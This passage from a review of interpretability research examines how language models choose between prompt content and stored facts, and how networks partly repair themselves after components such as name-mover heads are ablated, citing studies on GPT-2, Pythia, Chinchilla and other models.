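A shared signal of this kind is compatible with heads whose roles change, because a head could behave differently depending on the signal's value. But the prompts differ in their explicit instructions, and finding the signal that represents an instruction does not show what decides the answer when the prompt has none, as in the iPhone example.

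Another candidate is a small group of MLP neurons in the last layer, called *entropy neurons*. They write mostly in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. Since the model rescales its final vector before computing the logits, a large addition in those directions shrinks all the logits together. This lowers the model's confidence but barely changes how it ranks the answers. Earlier research had suggested that induction heads act on these neurons, which raised the possibility that the neurons restrain copying.

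*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used repeated false statements like the iPhone prompt and replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average. The source of the answer changed in only 0.1% to 1.0% of the prompts. In three of the models, this effect was larger than that of at least 98% of random groups of neurons. The entropy neurons therefore seem to matter more than most neurons, but they determine the source of very few answers.

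The direction of the changes supports the restraining role even less. If the neurons hold back copying in favour of memory, disabling them should turn remembered answers into copied ones:

| Model | Remembered answers that became copied, entropy neurons | Remembered answers that became copied, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
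| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The expected effect appeared in two models, and in the other three it was smaller than for random neurons. In every model except Mistral, disabling the entropy neurons turned some answers that came from neither the prompt nor memory into copied ones, at rates of 2.0% to 6.2%. Tighidet and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons inhibit copying, but it does not show that the neurons choose between the prompt and memory.

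The results also depend on the value that replaces the activation. In Llama-3-8B, using the average changed the source of the answer in 0.5% of the prompts, while using a value three standard deviations higher changed it in 99.5%. Such an extreme value may have disrupted the model. We would also expect the average to have little effect if the neurons mainly rescale the logits, because rescaling alone does not change which token ranks first.

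### How well known is the fact?

Fouilhé and colleagues tested which features of the input affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory, using 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They followed the design of Yu and colleagues, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and added five other kinds of fact.

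Larger models generally gave the remembered answer more often. Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and remembered answers was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes' sports and book authors. Part of this trend arises because larger models know more. Without a false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model tested answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest 53%. A model that has never stored a fact can't give the remembered answer, so we learn little about how it resolves conflicts when it follows the prompt instead.

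Yu and colleagues had found that models resist false statements more when the country appears often in text. This held clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models were trained on so much text that they store even rare facts securely, or that the measure of word frequency does not match their training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the two models gave the remembered capital only 0.0% and 2.1% of the time with this form of question, which leaves almost no variation for frequency to explain.

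Ortu and colleagues found that models gave the true answer more often when the false answer in the prompt was a similar word. Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer in almost 45% of prompts where the two were very similar, compared with 30% overall.

### Coherence and wording

Models are more likely to follow a false claim in the prompt when a longer, coherent passage elaborates on it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the prompt more often. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

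Coherence may not be the only cause, since the passage also adds length and may reinforce the claim. To separate length from content, the researchers inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In other families it often lowered the share, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in a Ministral-3 model. Length alone therefore can't explain why the coherent passage worked in every model. Repetition might explain part of the effect, since stating the false sentence twice raised the share to between 85% and 97% in the Pythia models.

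Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement in 93% of cases when unrelated text separated it from the question, but in only 41% when the researchers moved that text in front of the statement. This is puzzling because a simple account based on copying predicts that a statement has most influence when it comes immediately before the question.

Negation helps distinguish copying a word from using the meaning of a sentence. The researchers changed "is London" to "is not London", which gives the model no reason to answer "London". The share of answers taken from the prompt fell by 42 points in the largest Pythia model, but the smallest behaved almost as before. It apparently copied the city regardless of what the sentence meant.

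The wording of the question had some of the largest effects. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used the question-and-answer format. It gave the remembered capital 71% of the time when the prompt continued with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In the GPT-2 models, the differences between wordings reached only 7 to 16 percentage points.

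This seems to contradict the results for GPT-2 small, where a question produced far more true answers than a repeated sentence. The difference between the models probably explains much of this. GPT-2 small readily completes repeated text, while Qwen3-14B has had further training after pretraining and may treat a question as a request to use the statement before it. But the studies also used different facts and questions, and neither tested this explanation directly. The effect of training after pretraining also varies between models. On average, it reduced remembered answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and increased them by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

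### Three kinds of conflict

If wording has such large effects, some contradictions between studies may come from differences in what they asked the model to do. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, proposes that a different factor dominates in each of three situations:

- When the prompt contains only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most.
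- When the model has already stated its own answer, the outcome depends mainly on how well known the fact is.
- When the prompt says which source to use, the instruction dominates.

Jeripity Venkata tested five large models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The prompts contradicted the stored answers with one confident sentence, such as a false claim about who directed a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions.

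| Model | Document alone | After own answer, least popular third | After own answer, most popular third | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

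With the document alone, popularity made little difference except in Llama. It mattered much more, except in Gemini, after the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Gemini did resist the false claim when instructed to in the prompt. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of these conversations, so its low figures do not mean that it kept to its stored answer in all the other cases.

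How the model's earlier answer entered the conversation also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the false claim 98.2% of the time when it was told what it had said, but 84.0% of the time when its answer appeared as a previous turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation, but the follow-up message in the previous-turn version also began with "New source disagrees", which the other version did not include. That warning alone could make a model more cautious.

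Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer on every question where they gave either that answer or the one they remembered. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases. That instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the effect of the warning can't be separated from the effect of changing the task. The subject's popularity still mattered under this instruction, with Llama giving the false answer for 55.9% of the least popular subjects and 27.3% of the most popular.

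The claim about document quality has less direct support because it rests on comparing two earlier studies. In the 2021 study, researchers replaced a name in an existing passage, and models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time. In the 2024 study, researchers wrote fluent passages around the false claim, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence but did not vary coherence in the new experiments. The rise that Fouilhé and colleagues found in all 31 models supports this explanation, but the median rise was 19 points, well below the gap between the two earlier studies. That gap may also reflect differences between the models they tested.

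The framework helps decide which results to compare, but a prompt's type does not fully determine the outcome. Fouilhé and colleagues never asked their models to commit to an answer, yet popularity affected the results for many of the models, and wording could reverse the result. Pandere and colleagues also presented false statements alone, and their instruction-tuned models accepted only 22% to 37% of them, compared with 85% to 99% here. The popularity of the facts can't explain that gap, since Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini accepted false claims about even the most popular subjects at least 97% of the time. The gap is more likely due to the models and the prompt format, because Pandere and colleagues used much smaller models and left out the chat template.

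### Text against images

Models that accept both images and text can face the same kind of conflict, and two studies of them seem to reach opposite conclusions. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* that images override stored knowledge. They showed models absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, followed by the words "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the image, but only 17% with it, while the probability of "sun" rose to 26%. Across all the scenes, LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured the usual answer in only 27% of cases and Gemma-3-12B in 24%. The attention heads that promoted the image's answer directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 28% for those that promoted the usual answer.

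Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that images can strengthen stored knowledge instead. The difference lies in the task. In their experiments, the false claim was always in the text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The question then referred to the tower either by name or with a picture, so the picture identified the subject but did not contradict what the model knew. They included only cases in which the model could recognise the subject and recall the fact when there was no conflict. The table shows how often some of the seven models gave the remembered answer:

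| Model | Fact asked for | Subject named in text | Subject shown in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Birth year of a celebrity | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Artist of a work | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Artist of a work | 13.1% | 6.7% |

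The effect varied by fact and by model. Gemma-3-27B showed little difference between text and pictures on most facts. Size alone does not explain this, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed a gap.

### How attention to the prompt suppresses recall

Paraselli and colleagues looked for the cause in the smaller model of each family. They first disabled the MLPs at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. This moved the models away from the remembered answer when the subject appeared in a picture, but made much less difference when it appeared as a name, as if those MLPs were already contributing little.

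They considered two explanations. The MLPs might always recall less for names than for pictures, or attention to the false statement might suppress recall that would otherwise be strong. To tell these apart, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement. For names, the models then shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. When the researchers also restored the MLPs' outputs from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared.

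This is good causal evidence for suppression, which seems to work as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention brings information about the false statement to the subject's name.
2. This information changes the input of the MLPs at the name, and they add less of the stored fact.
3. Later heads find less of the remembered answer to move to the last position, so the answer in the prompt prevails.

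Blocking the same attention made little difference for pictures. The researchers suggest that a model needs more layers to turn a picture into a representation it can match to the text. By then, the MLPs have already added the stored fact. To test this, they inserted the picture's internal vectors from later layers into the first layer, so that the model began with a picture it had already identified. Remembered answers fell to near the level seen with names, though in Ministral this required vectors from the last layers.

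This suppression works in the opposite direction from the one in GPT-2 small, where late heads reduced the copied answer. Both can occur in the same network, because one acts on recall at the subject and the other on copying at the last position. An analysis of GPT-2 small that relies on the logit lens could overlook suppressed recall, because the logit lens shows what a component adds to each answer, but not what an MLP would have added if it had received different information.

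A change to the prompt had much the same effect as the internal interventions. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the false statement with a picture, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". The models then gave more remembered answers than before when the question used the name, and fewer when it used the same picture. A different picture of the same subject reduced them less, so the suppression seems to depend on how closely the early representations match. Even when the models reasoned in writing before answering, remembered answers were still 16 to 31 percentage points more common for pictures than for names.

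## What happens when the mechanism in use is removed?

In the conflict experiments, disabling or strengthening a few heads could change which answer prevailed. In other cases, researchers disable the components that produce an answer and the answer hardly changes, because later components then add more to it or oppose it less. Researchers call this partial recovery *self-repair*. A network may therefore have a second route to an answer that is hidden in normal use, and a small effect from disabling a component doesn't prove that the component was unimportant.

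### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found the best-known case in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduced two people and then had one give something to the other. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of prompts. The average *margin*, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, was 3.56.

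The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which carry out three main steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Two of them are induction heads, which here supply a position instead of copying the next word.
2. At the last word, four heads read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three *name-mover heads* therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

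Two more heads attend to a name and lower its logit, the opposite of what the name movers do. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they make the model less confident, which reduces the loss when its guess is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later found that one of them suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, which is called *copy suppression*. Both negative name movers are in the last two layers, like the two heads that suppressed the false answer in the iPhone prompts.

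To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The margin fell by only 5% because other heads were now raising the logit of the right name. They called the eight most influential of these *backup heads*. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause.

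Backup heads complicate the usual test of a circuit, which is whether it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin. But with the name movers removed from both, only the full model still answers correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and compares the two margins. Their 26-head circuit did well when they removed random heads or one whole group. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit is still incomplete.

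### Repair in a larger model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of all later layers can change in response.

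For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call the *Hydra effect* after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

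A simplified example, adapted from theirs, shows why ablation can't distinguish cancellation from backup. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a logit. In one network, a later component cancels this by subtracting whatever the early one adds, so the logit is always 0. In another, the later component is a backup that adds 2 only when the early one is ablated, so the logit is always 2. Ablating the early component leaves the logit unchanged in both networks.

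### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for repair on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and ablating one head at a time. They define

self-repair = change in the logit of the right token − change in the head's direct effect

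If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair for each head over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers were partly repaired in every model, but the amount of repair varied widely from token to token. The same head could be barely repaired on one token and overcompensated on another, so that the model predicted the right token more strongly without it. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of that effect hardly predicted the loss after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two causes that each account for part of it.

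One is normalisation, the rescaling of the final vector before the logits. It divides the vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's size. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, removing it makes the vector smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

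As an invented example, suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Shrinking the vector by only 2% offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component behaves differently.

Rushing and Nanda isolated normalisation as a cause of repair in the last layer of Pythia models. Attention and the MLP run in parallel there, so only normalisation comes after the heads, and Rushing and Nanda still measured repair. They give about 30% as a rough indication of normalisation's share, but describe the figure in one place as a share of the repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect.

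The other cause is a small number of MLP neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. In Llama-7B, where a layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In a Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, but these changes largely cancelled out.

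### Searching for backups after the removal

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method. The researcher supplies a set of main heads, and the method scores every other head by

score = effect of ablating it with the main heads gone − effect of ablating it with them in place

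It measures each effect as the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability, so it doesn't require the correct answer. For example, a hypothetical backup head whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.30 scores 0.29. A head with the same effect in both conditions scores 0, whether that effect is large or zero.

In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the main heads, the method had to pick out the eight known backups from 141 candidates. Its score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 77% for the best that used only the model without its name movers. Other heads still took some of the top places, so the method's average precision was 0.56, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first.

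Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of similar size would produce the same ranking. They found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers. When these sets were used in place of the name movers, the chance of ranking a backup higher was 40%, no better than guessing. Fixing the normalisation factor at its normal value raised that chance for the true name movers from 94% to 98%, so normalisation doesn't explain the result either.

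The researchers ran a causal test of whether the backups sustain the answer. In this version of the task, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads in the same way lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, a figure that varied widely between runs. The high-scoring heads therefore contribute to the repair, and they evidently include some that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

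The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score agreed with measured repair better than chance in 11 of 12 tests with other main heads and tasks, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method completed circuits better than random heads did, but it outperformed the next-strongest induction heads in only five of them.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, and prove that a perfectly dormant head can look identical to an irrelevant one until the main heads are removed. The known backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin before anything was removed, so they were not dormant in this sense.

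### A response in proportion to the signal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already respond to the signal in the intact model. On their account, ablation changes the signal but doesn't switch any components on. Comparing the model with and without the signal can't test this, because it gives only two points, so the researchers varied the signal's strength in steps.

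Their main task was to judge factual statements as true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. If such a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its opposite, the researchers set it to

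activation = (a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

With λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally. With λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and with λ = −1 it carries the opposite signal. At each setting, they measured the contribution E of a later component by giving that component the activation it has on the opposite statement and recording how far the margin fell. A positive E supports the correct verdict and a negative E opposes it. They propose the law

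E = own + γ × λ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. The researchers call a component a *counterweight* if its γ is negative and a *relay* if its γ is positive. They fitted one γ per component, but separate values of *own* for true and false statements.

Putting their fitted values for true statements into the law gives these contributions for two neurons:

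| Signal λ | Mistral neuron (own −0.404, γ −0.399) | Gemma neuron (own −0.332, γ −0.727) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.80 | −1.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | about 0 | 0.40 |

Removing the signal raises the Mistral neuron's contribution by 0.40. In an ablation study this would look like repair, but the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict, half as strongly as before. The Gemma neuron starts to push toward the correct verdict only once the core signal is partly reversed.

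Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found 68 with a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven hardly responded and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers had picked components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions don't describe a model's components in general. Slopes tended to be steeper where a component's input weights lined up with the core neuron's output, which supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation.

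They then applied the law to GPT-2 small by varying the signal from two of its three name movers. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, and seven of them fitted the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, was seven times the next largest and belonged to the negative name mover known for copy suppression. Five of the seven backup heads in those layers were among the heads that fitted, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the other two barely responded. The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It became nearly straight when they also controlled the copy-suppression head, through which it receives much of the signal.

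### How much does the law establish?

The law holds only between λ = −1 and λ = 1. Beyond the opposite signal, the responses level off. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three settings and used it to predict two more. The predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance in the four models. But the two predicted settings lay between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicted them considerably better. The results show a smooth, nearly linear response, but not an exactly proportional one. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statement pairs. A component that switched on at a different signal strength for each pair could produce a similar average, so testing single prompts would be stricter.

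Under the law, a component with a negative slope can support the right answer throughout and support it more as the signal weakens, so a negative slope also doesn't mean that the component opposes the answer in the intact model. The backup heads seem to support the answer in this way, since Gong and colleagues measured a combined contribution of 0.57 before the removal and 1.68 after it. "Released opposition" is therefore a poor description of the backup heads, though it fits the copy-suppression head well.

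The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests, because ablation changes no weights and any response to it must already be built into the network. They still differ on whether a backup responds gradually or only after a failure. The evidence favours a gradual response, because Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more with each name mover removed.

### Measuring both responses separately

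An experiment on compression helps to separate released opposition from rising support. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, wanted to know why storing weights at lower precision, or deleting parts of a model, can harm large models more than small ones. They used the task with two names. After zeroing the heads that retrieve the right name, they split the result exactly:

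remaining loss = removed contribution − released suppression − change in other components − effect of normalisation

"Released suppression" is the change in two copy-suppression heads per model. "Change in other components" covers all remaining heads and MLPs. The researchers adjusted the damage so that each of six Pythia models lost a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits:

| Model | Removed contribution | Released suppression | Change in other components | Normalisation | Remaining loss |
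|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative loss means that the margin was larger after the damage than before. In the smallest model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression. In the next two, nearly all of it came from other components. The three largest models showed both responses, but the two together made up for much less of the damage. GPT-2 XL fell in between. After losing its ten strongest retrieval heads, it recovered 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components.

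The two responses also have different triggers. Gupta and colleagues kept the retrieval heads active but blocked their output from reaching certain later heads. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they did after a full ablation, but the backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. Copy suppression thus seems to depend on receiving the retrieved signal directly, while backup heads seem to respond to some wider change in the network after a full ablation.

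Both accounts are therefore partly right. The copy-suppression heads fit the idea of opposition that is already present and weakens when its target does, while the backup heads look more like the recruited components that co-ablation is used to find. The table doesn't separate the two cleanly, because it counts an MLP neuron that merely reduces its opposition to the answer under "other components". That column therefore probably includes some weakened opposition.

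Heads in large models can respond to the removal even when their total contribution changes little. In the 12B model, the other heads' contributions rose by only 0.07 in total, but when the researchers held the 34 most responsive heads at their normal outputs, the remaining loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. When they also held the suppression heads, it reached 1.02, which was more than the contribution the researchers had removed. Large models may spread the response over many heads whose changes partly cancel, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

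### Why would a network repair itself?

No one ablates a model's heads during normal use, so the capacity for repair needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so rewards spare copies. Dropout may contribute in GPT-2 small, but it can't be necessary, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still showed the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that weight updates occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way.

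Rushing and Nanda prefer a different idea, *iterative inference*. Many layers may treat the vector they receive as a draft of the prediction and try to reduce its remaining error. If an early head has already copied "Mary", later heads have nothing left to do. If it hasn't, the task is still open, and the next head capable of it takes over. Some evidence fits:

- Backup heads move names on ordinary text without any ablation, so they have a use of their own.
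- When the researchers gave the backup heads the internal vectors that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names.
- Some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if it marked the job as done.

Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that each layer improves the same guess. Networks do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or the earlier heads they depend on, though Rushing and Nanda base this only on informal observation. The idea is also hard to reconcile with circuits that have several dependent steps, like the one for names. It may therefore apply only to simple operations at the end of a computation, such as copying a name into the output.

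Some self-repair probably has no purpose. Normalisation, for example, amplifies what is left after any removal that shrinks the vector. Copy suppression may also exist for a reason other than self-repair. In the four smaller Pythia models, the margin rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects this overshoot. The two largest models had no overshoot, and suppression offset only about 5% of the margin in the 12B model, compared with 25% in the 410M model. However, the overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with all other tokens instead of with the other name.

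These explanations can each be true of different components. Weight decay should gradually erode a circuit that never lowers the training loss, which makes it hard to explain why components that serve only as backups would persist. Explanations that give the components a regular job avoid this problem.

### Errors in ablation studies

Self-repair makes a removed component look less important than it was. The name movers produce most of the right answer in GPT-2 small, yet removing all three reduces the margin by 5% to 11%, depending on the set-up. The backups also look unimportant while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues found that removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately.

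Looking only at outputs can also distort comparisons between models. A loss of about 0.8 logits from the retrieval heads caused no output damage in Pythia-410M but 0.58 logits of damage in Pythia-12B, which would make the heads seem less important in the smaller model. The same problem arises when heads are degraded rather than deleted. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

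The value that replaces a component's output also matters, and Ahmad and colleagues' scale quantifies the difference. If a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −2, which goes beyond the opposite signal. Setting it to zero on the false statement corresponds to λ = 2, which doubles the normal signal instead of removing it. Using an average gives a λ closer to 0 overall, but not for every prompt. For one of GPT-2 small's name movers, λ fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another.

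Researchers can reduce these errors, though each method has a drawback. Measuring a head's direct effect avoids later compensation, but misses heads that work through others, such as those that steer the name movers away from "John". It also counts in full any effect that a later layer cancels. Holding later components at their normal outputs reveals how much they compensate, but combines internal values that may never occur together on real text. Removing groups of heads exposes backups only if the researcher already suspects which heads belong together, or has a method such as co-ablation to find them.

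Rushing and Nanda consider the problem manageable for finding circuits, because the search only involves deciding whether each component belongs. Most components matter so little that an important one still stands out when the network partly compensates for its removal. This argument is weakest on narrow tasks where the compensation is nearly complete, such as the task with two names.

The same doubt applies to some negative results from other experiments. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads in larger models hurt learning from examples no more than ablating random heads did, as long as the function-vector heads stayed in place. Either the induction heads contribute little to that task, or other heads make up for their loss. The informal observation that induction heads are rarely repaired supports the first explanation. The weaker repair in large Pythia models also supports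 it, though that result comes from a different task. Repeating the ablation with the remaining heads held at their normal outputs would test this directly.
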